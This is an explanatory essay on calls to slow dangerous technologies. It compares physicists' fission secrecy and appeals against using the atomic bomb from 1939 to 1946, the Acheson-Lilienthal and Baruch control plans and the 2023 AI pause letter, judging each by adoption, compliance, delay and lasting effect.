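# Calls to slow dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI, and how they fared

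## What a call for restraint asks, and how to judge whether it worked

A call for restraint is a request that people hold back a technology they could develop or use. Those who make the call sometimes want the technology never built, but more often they want it built later or more slowly, or want the knowledge behind it kept among few people. Many of them invented the technology or work on it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new findings on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes an atomic bomb possible. In the 1970s molecular biologists asked one another to suspend some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could continue safely. In March 2023 many AI scientists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's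 GPT-4.

When people who understand a technology ask others to slow it down, the request can be judged by whether the technology slowed and whether slowing it helped. A request can pass one test and fail the other, since people may follow a pointless request or ignore a wise one. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by historians in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compares early nuclear research, the gene-splicing of the 1970s and the lie detector. It concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria (agreed stops to a defined activity, for a set time or until a condition holds) have rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. That judgement rests on three cases, and "enough" is a demanding test. A moratorium that isn't enough by itself may still give officials and citizens months in which to write lasting rules.

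### Humility as something institutions do

People who call for restraint are asking somebody to admit that they may be mistaken. Institutional humility is an institution's admission that it may misjudge a technology, put into practice through delay, outside review or reversible steps. Putting it into practice matters most, because modesty in individuals is common and changes little. In Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), Craig Venter, who helped to map the human genome, recalls estimating twenty years ago that biologists knew less than 1% about how its genes function, and he sees little progress since. His view does not require any laboratory to change what it does. In *Final response*, Jasanoff also distinguishes the humility she recommends, a collective practice with mechanisms to support it, from a personal attitude.

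*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) retells the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died. The engineers had a procedure for raising their warning, but it gave them no power to stop the launch.

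Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) uses "technologies" to mean methods and settled habits of thought. She argues that governments have concentrated on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she calls technologies of hubris. People who use these methods become confident about what the methods cover and give too little weight to what they leave out. For example, toxicologists assess chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. The methods also exclude anyone who cannot phrase an objection in the experts' terms, and their users tend to draw only the lessons from a disaster that fit their existing assumptions. After a US-designed factory in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands, the chemical industry improved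 its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a method for assessing the effects of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

Jasanoff's technologies of humility would supplement prediction with questions about framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Framing concerns what problem the technology is supposed to solve and whether people have defined it too narrowly. Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt, including through poverty, place or isolation, which statistical risk groups tend to miss. Distribution concerns who gains and who loses. Learning concerns how anyone can find these things out, and how institutions can take in experience that people interpret differently. Jasanoff wants citizens to help answer all these questions while research is still at an early stage.

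Her argument is mainly about who takes part in decisions, and a government could put all four questions to its citizens without slowing research. Jasanoff makes the link to restraint later, in *We need technologies of humility*, where she pleads for time to stop and consider every new technology. She acknowledges that participation can come too late to matter, that openness can inflame a dispute, and that the force of her four points is untested. The questions also apply to the call for restraint. A pause has losers too, such as a patient waiting for a treatment, and the scientists who draft the request may have framed the danger to suit what they know how to fix.

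### What a call can ask for

Szilard asked for secrecy, which lets research continue but limits who learns of it. A pause with an end date lets everyone see in advance how long the work will stop, and so what they would give up, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. A pause that lasts until a condition is met ties the restart to knowledge, but somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a vague one invites endless dispute. The 2023 letter combined both kinds of pause. Its signatories asked for six months, and they also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

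A ban has no set end date, and its effect depends on where it sets the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an AI ban under which states would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and would check one another's compliance. A request for a slower pace lets the work continue. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an AI laboratory can slow down by giving a smaller share of its computing power to research on stronger systems, while safety research continues. Shared control requires the owner to give the technology up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes early proposals that nations surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

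Some calls for restraint don't ask for any delay today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a halt to dangerous AI work from an "Off Switch", its term for the technical means and the capacity to carry out a halt if one became necessary. Such a switch provides option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The length of a pause matters as much as its kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a five-year pause might be much less dangerous than the present race but might still be too short. People who sign the same request also don't always want the same thing. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), researchers interviewed experts about why they signed the 2023 letter. All of them wanted to slow down, but each had different views of the letter, the risks and the remedies. A signatory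 who mainly wanted to draw attention to the subject could count the letter a success even if no laboratory paused.

### Why holding back is hard

Someone asked to slow down often cannot safely do so alone. In a race, each side hurries because it fears that another will get there first. Gan considers two powers developing AI. If only one stops, it falls behind. If both stop, both are better off than if both had hurried, because each faces less danger and neither falls behind. But each would gain still more by advancing in secret while the other kept its word, and each knows that the other is tempted. Both may therefore keep racing towards a result that neither wants. Game theorists set this reasoning out as a table of payoffs, but it holds without numbers because it rests on each side's fear of the other.

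The usual answer is verification, which lets outsiders check that a promised limit is being kept. Barnett argues that almost any sustained restraint between states requires it. A leader does have some leeway for a limited time because, according to Gan, a follower that relies partly on copying has less to copy once the leader stops.

Timing would make restraint difficult even without rivals. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this to the people and firms that by then have an interest in the technology continuing. Competition adds to the difficulty. *Collingridge and the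 dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reports that Collingridge thought rivalry between firms or nations narrows the options anyone considers and makes the people in charge less critical.

His advice to decision-makers, which did not depend on better forecasts, was to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find and correct quickly, and to avoid large fixed costs they would hate to write off.

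The law article finds the dilemma real but far from absolute. Regulators have done well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant; where engineers could build precaution into the equipment and routines, as in civil aviation; and where the danger came from research itself rather than from products already in use. They have struggled with new mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how society responds, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. If this is right, a call addressed to a few hundred laboratories should fare better than one addressed to an industry with customers. The historians' remark about technologies that escape the laboratory suggests the same.

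Barnett has worked out in detail how the late half of the dilemma applies to AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to build the capacity for restraint now, at what he considers a modest cost. The early half of the dilemma remains, as he partly concedes, because nobody may recognise the point of no return. *An International Agreement* argues for stopping early because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, but a sceptic can cite the same ignorance as a reason to continue development and learn more.

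### Five yardsticks

Whether a call "worked" breaks down into five questions, which apply equally to physicists, biologists and AI companies.

1. Was the request adopted: did the people with the power to grant it do so, in a rule, a treaty or a public promise?
2. Did the people it covered obey it?
3. How much delay resulted, compared with what would have happened anyway?
4. Did anyone use the time for the purpose the callers had in mind?
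5. Did the limit last?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose forty laboratories in three countries are working on a soil microbe that digests plastic. Its inventors ask that nobody release it outdoors until someone has measured how fast it spreads. Research funders in two of the countries, which have thirty of the laboratories, make the request a condition of their grants; the third country ignores it. Twenty-nine of the thirty laboratories comply, and one secretly runs a trial on a farm. The first permitted release comes twenty months behind schedule, but a queue for permits would have held it up for eight months anyway, so the request delayed it by twelve. During that year, two groups measure the spread in sealed greenhouses while the rest wait. The rule lasts six years, until a new government drops it.

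By these measures, the call was partly adopted and well obeyed, and it delayed the work by a year, which two groups put to real use. No single grade sums up these results. If all forty laboratories had obeyed and nobody had run the greenhouse tests, the call would have done better on adoption and obedience, but the pause would have achieved less, because any danger would only have been postponed by a year. A call that fails on adoption can also do some good if a few laboratories read it and start the tests on their own initiative.

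### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, what would have happened without the call or the pause. Even the delay in the invented case rests on a guess about the permit queue. Suppose ten years go by and the microbe harms nothing. The greenhouse tests may have shown that it spread fast, so biologists redesigned it before release, in which case the caution worked. The tests may instead have shown that it dies outdoors within days, in which case there was never a danger and the pause took a year to establish that. Or perhaps nobody learned anything and the microbe happened to be harmless. The public sees the same uneventful decade in all three cases, so the absence of harm doesn't show whether the caution worked or was needless.

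Better evidence can sometimes tell these histories apart. The test results would do so, and so might the outcome in the third country, where laboratories released the microbe on schedule, if its soils were similar. Where scientists understand how a harm occurs, they can estimate what the precaution prevented. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that projected radiation deaths among the public from the 2011 reactor failures at Fukushima, Japan, round to zero. The article attributes the low exposures to the evacuation, which someone who saw only the projected deaths might call pointless. It adds that the upheaval itself caused roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Physicists can estimate the dose residents would have received had they stayed, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for a technology without a track record. Jasanoff also warns that the causes of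 even an undisputed failure are open to many interpretations.

Calls that people refused are also hard to judge. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of learning about a dangerous technology, judges the 2023 AI letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. The point about learning is fair, since a pause would have postponed some of it, but a few years without significant harm are only weak evidence against a warning about a rare disaster. For example, Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per shuttle launch, while its engineers put the risk near 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, twenty launches in a row would still all succeed about 82% of the time, so twenty safe launches would barely help anyone choose between the two figures.

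It is fairer, then, to judge a call by what the callers could know and by how much harm each kind of error would do. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms so as to miss few heart attacks, and criminal courts let some guilty people go so as to convict few innocent ones. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. By that rule, it can be right to give a warning that later proves mistaken. But the rule covers only whether to take a warning seriously. How long to wait and what to give up meanwhile also depend on the harm done by waiting, which can include deaths, as the evacuation showed.

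## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons, particles from atomic nuclei, could break uranium into lighter elements. Physicists soon worked out that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. Each split, or fission, releases very little, but if it also frees two or more neutrons that split further nuclei, the number of fissions multiplies at each step. With enough of the right material, such a chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. In January 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons a fission frees, so nobody could say whether a chain reaction was possible.

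Leo Szilard had worried about this for more than five years. He thought of a chain reaction in London in 1933, when he knew of no element that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what followed from letters and interviews. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. He expected most people to think any such step premature until it was too late to take one, the same dilemma that Collingridge described forty-five years later. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

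### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely effect and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions. In Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Isidor Rabi objects that a patient with pneumonia gets excited about a 10 per cent chance of dying, even if the doctor calls it remote.

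On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission frees neutrons. The Columbia physicists had made the same finding and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia.

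Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go with the majority, and he asked the journal to wait. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points to this vote as a good way to handle cases where any one of several people can release something dangerous. In such cases, the most optimistic person decides for all, even if the rest think it unwise. Voting removes this bias toward release, but only among the people who vote, and Joliot-Curie's group was not part of the meeting.

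At the end of March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals, which would record who had discovered what and when but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Support came quickly. In Britain Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts but went along with the plan.

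The French refused. Weart lists their reasons, and most of them were sensible given what they knew:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected useful power from uranium long before any bomb.
- If they kept quiet and others published, they might lose both the credit and the money for developing nuclear power.
- The plan seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight.
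- Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had observed the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction. The French took this to mean that the secret was out. The US government's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a similar reason: one letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

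On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries in Berlin. By the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Weart thinks that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because by Ord's account Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Silence in Paris would therefore have gained months, perhaps only a few. But only Paris and Columbia were racing to count the neutrons, though the French and Fermi believed that laboratories everywhere were doing so. The two groups could have kept the secret for some time if each had known that the other was its only competitor.

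### Silence in the American journals in 1940

The war that began in September 1939 stopped fission researchers in Germany, France and Britain from publishing, but those in America continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act, and proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

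Szilard first withheld his own long paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper on making a new fissionable element, plutonium, from ordinary uranium, and agreed to delay publishing it. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without realizing what it meant for bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

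Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, used his seat on one of its committees to write to journal editors and ask them to send fission papers to his group before printing them. Sensitive papers would go only to a few researchers and be published later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. According to TIME, voluntary censorship later spread to all American scientific journals, and the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

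The restrictions on publishing succeeded in that physicists adopted and obeyed them, and they lasted. The army was not ready to loosen them and make useful results generally available until April 1946 (APS News, 2024). But American physicists never stopped the research itself, and from 1942 the government funded it on an enormous scale.

### What the secrecy changed

Fermi's unpublished measurement of how much carbon absorbs neutrons is the usual evidence that secrecy mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, in which a rare heavy form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy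 water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Ord thinks that withholding it probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this after recalculating both sides' experiments. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a material absorbs neutrons. A German theorist had estimated that a carbon reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe measured 7.5 ± 1 for carbon, partly because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi used the same wrong value, and his encouraging result of 3.0 in April 1940 was close to the truth only by luck. The graphite itself made a larger difference. With the error corrected, the value is about 7.7 for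 the Siemens graphite that Bothe tested and 4.1 for the best American graphite, because the German material contained far more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

German physicists did find the boron, and the army's review of February 1942 acknowledged their finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. American manufacturers had unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, but Germany had lost its imports of American coke in 1940 and needed its remaining coke for steel.

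If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would only have confirmed what Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted in 1939, and the Germans would still have needed clean graphite. A trusted measurement might have led them to look for boron sooner, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that his firm could have delivered a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. But the first American reactor needed about 250 tons. Ord himself adds that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in 1940 and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

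For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen a danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently checked them. She finds that Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military. The later secrecy probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways events could have gone, but it may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The evidence on graphite supports the same conclusion.

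The lack of published fission research also alerted Soviet physicists to the secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through recent foreign journals and found no articles on fission. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when well-known names vanished from the journals. The historians in Issues in Science and Technology credit it to Igor Kurchatov, later head of the Soviet project, and his colleagues, and several people may well have noticed. The inference probably mattered little, since Stalin would have known about the bomb research without Flerov's letter. A Soviet agent in London had passed on a summary of the British work in September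 1941, and others had reported on the American, British and German projects by early 1942. Censorship also seems to have achieved little, since the Soviets overlooked even the published Berkeley paper on a step toward producing plutonium until spies pointed it out three years later.

Secrecy also harmed the side that practised it. The German army gave up its leading role in Germany's atomic project in 1942, but the Americans, who did surprisingly little spying on Germany, did not know. In 1943 some of them began theoretical work on radioactive poisons for food supplies because they feared that the Germans might already have such poisons. Many scientists had joined the American project only to get the bomb before Hitler. Albert Einstein, who had signed Szilard's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the bomb, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany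 would fail. Ord suggests that some scientists might have stopped work if they had learned the truth in 1942. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory when he learned it in late 1944, but hardly anyone followed him.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists to study bomb designs. Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth. He asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, fuse together. If the burning air gained more energy from fusion than it lost, the fire would spread around the planet.

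The physicists therefore had to compare how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. Very hot air loses energy because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full comparison in a 1946 technical report, using deliberately high guesses for the fusion rate where they had no measurements. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. The three physicists still called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Ord reports that the first calculations, in 1942, had already satisfied the group, including Teller.

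Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, had taken the danger seriously enough to say that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that any such probability had existed and called ignition impossible. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* accepts Buck's account of the limit because Compton lived three more years and never disputed it, but his silence is weak evidence. A comparison of energy rates doesn't produce a probability, and a result just under the limit sounds like an embellishment added in retelling. Taken at face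 value, a limit of three in a million for a world of 2.3 billion people means accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

No outsider judged whether the risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. Oppenheimer told Compton, a few theorists did the calculations, and a few scientists and officials let the project continue. One physicist complained that the question had got into a document sent to Washington, so officials kept rediscovering it and asking again. The public heard nothing for years. The physicists were careful, but those who checked the danger also wanted the bomb, and secrecy ruled out independent review. Ord argues that a second team should have repeated the work and a third should have argued against proceeding. He cites a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because Los Alamos had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The comparison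 is somewhat unfair, because the physicists overlooked a reaction in 1954 but deliberately exaggerated one in the ignition study. Still, it shows that excellent physicists could make a large mistake in a related calculation, and an estimated risk of three in a million means little if the method has even a one per cent chance of being wrong.

### Appeals to the statesmen

Bohr joined the project from occupied Denmark in 1943 and thought mostly about what would follow the war. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb and wanted the Western allies to approach Stalin before using theirs, so that the three powers could agree on how to control the weapon while they were still allies. Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who encouraged him to try Churchill. Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and rejected the idea out of hand. Roosevelt was friendly when he met Bohr in August, but in September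 he and Churchill initialled a memorandum at his home in Hyde Park that ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

In hindsight, Ord thinks the plan had little downside, because Stalin's spies were already supplying the secrets. But for the same reason, Bohr's offer would have given Stalin little he lacked. The Baruch Plan proposed international control again in 1946, after the bomb had been used.

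By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and the scientists in Chicago, whose main work was done, had time to debate using the bomb against Japan. A committee of seven, led by James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report on 11 June. They argued that America could not keep its lead for long and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If an arms race was inevitable, they wrote, America should delay its start by not using the bomb. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but was told that Stimson was away. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. The report got no further than Stimson's office, and it is unclear whether he ever read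 it.

The Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that it be dropped on Japan without warning. It did ask its Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) whether a harmless demonstration could end the war. The panel replied on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to do so and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It claimed no special competence in political and military questions, and it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand. That last recommendation led only to a casual remark by President Truman to Stalin in July about a powerful new weapon.

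On 12 July Farrington Daniels, who by then ran the Chicago laboratory, asked 150 of its scientists which of five procedures for using new weapons against Japan came closest to their own preference.

| Procedure (shortened) | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use them in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
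| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate them publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep them secret and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nearly three quarters chose a demonstration followed by a new chance to surrender. But nobody had defined a "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant a blast over empty land or the destruction of a base. Compton later added up the first three rows and reported that 87% had accepted military use, at least if other means failed. He passed the poll to the army officers in charge of the project, and it had no visible effect.

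Szilard's petition of 17 July had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and still refused, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it. According to other accounts, Szilard gave it to Compton, who forwarded it to the army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it there until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. All the accounts agree that Truman never saw it. The Allies' final demand to Japan, issued on 26 July, threatened destruction but did not mention a new weapon. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August had killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year.

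### Too late, or without access?

These appeals failed partly because they came late. Szilard's petition is dated the day after the first bomb test, and even Franck's committee reported ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation. By then the government had spent nearly two billion dollars and trained the bomber crews. But Bohr put his case to Churchill more than a year before Hiroshima, when no bomb had been built, and he also failed to persuade him.

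Lack of access also helps explain why some of the appeals failed, but not all of them. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small group of senior officials, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought about the bomb's consequences far more than the politicians had. These restrictions hindered both Franck's report and the petition. Bohr, however, spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill in person. Szilard handed Byrnes a memorandum before the first test and argued with him in person, and Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for its money. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel, who had the best access, advised using the bomb.

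The attempts at secrecy are a better test, because physicists made nearly the same request twice. In the spring of 1939 they could not agree to withhold fission papers. In the summer of 1940 American editors and laboratories agreed within weeks, even though the French results had been public for a year. Access had improved a little, since Breit wrote as a member of an Academy committee, while Szilard had written as a private person without a job. The bigger change was that France was falling to the German army, and physicists who had thought secrecy improper now wanted it themselves. No comparable event changed the minds of the men who heard the later appeals. Churchill opposed any concession to the Soviets, and Byrnes, according to Szilard, thought that possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

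## International control and the hydrogen bomb, 1946–1955

By the autumn of 1945 James Byrnes had found that the bomb did not make the Soviets easier to manage, so he turned to cooperation. In Moscow that December, Stalin agreed that the new United Nations should form a commission to study the control of atomic energy. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and some of its senior officials seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows the attempt at international control from the first memoranda to its collapse at the end of 1946.

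### An owner for the dangerous steps

In January 1946 Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on international control, which gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three others were company executives. The fifth, Robert Oppenheimer, taught the rest nuclear physics and led the drafting. After seven weeks they set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

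The consultants first considered a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be a sufficient safeguard. A plant that makes fuel for power stations does almost the same work as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. A single large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, who would be needed to recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Worst of all, nations that kept their own plants would go on suspecting one another of cheating, which would give each a strong reason to cheat too.

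Their alternative relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits are rare. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that can be turned into bomb material once uranium has started the process. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Nations and companies could do the safer work under licence, making radioactive materials for medicine, running small research reactors, and generating power with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", meaning mixed with something that spoiled it for bombs.

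Common ownership would make verification much easier, because any uranium mine run by a government would itself be a violation. Inspectors would not have to trace the ore, as they would if governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, and other nations could respond without waiting to see a bomb. The consultants called this warning a "red light". They admitted that a government might hide a single site, but thought nobody could hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb.

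A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and a United Nations guard could do little to stop it. Because the agreement might break down in this way, the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one nation seized those within its borders, the others would have similar ones within theirs, and nobody would start far behind.

The plan had two weak points, denaturing and the transition to international control. Leslie Groves and several scientists soon criticised denaturing as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that later experience did not bear out. Without it, the licensed power stations would have been much more dangerous than the consultants supposed. During the transition, the United States would hand over information first, then plants, and bombs only late in the process, but the consultants did not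 say when it would stop making new ones. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable nation up to a year on a five-year bomb project. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as a small loss, since the American monopoly would end anyway.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote the proposal. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan of his own.

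| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages the most dangerous; private firms mine and refine | Nations keep them |
| Early steps | Share information in stages; take over raw materials | Survey each nation's resources, including Soviet ones | Sign a treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late, on a date to be negotiated | Given up late | Destroyed within three months |
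| Violations | A warning to which other nations can respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Punished under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left for negotiation | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

The quarrel came to centre on the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block the Council's decisions, so a permanent member that broke the agreement could block its own punishment, which Baruch would not accept. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all thought the point had little practical value, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even with war, however the Council voted. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much to the American public that he had little room to compromise on it.

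The order of the steps mattered more, because each government wanted the other to disarm or reveal its secrets first. Wallace observed that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important, and Washington could then have walked away having given up little. Gromyko's plan put the United States at a similar disadvantage, because it would have had to destroy its bombs while relying on Soviet law to punish Soviet violations.

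By the middle of 1946 Truman's officials had lost any hope they had for the talks, and the American and Soviet governments continued them mainly for propaganda. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The two abstentions were enough to end the plan, because it still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto, and it would have been useless without their participation anyway.

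### Why the plan failed

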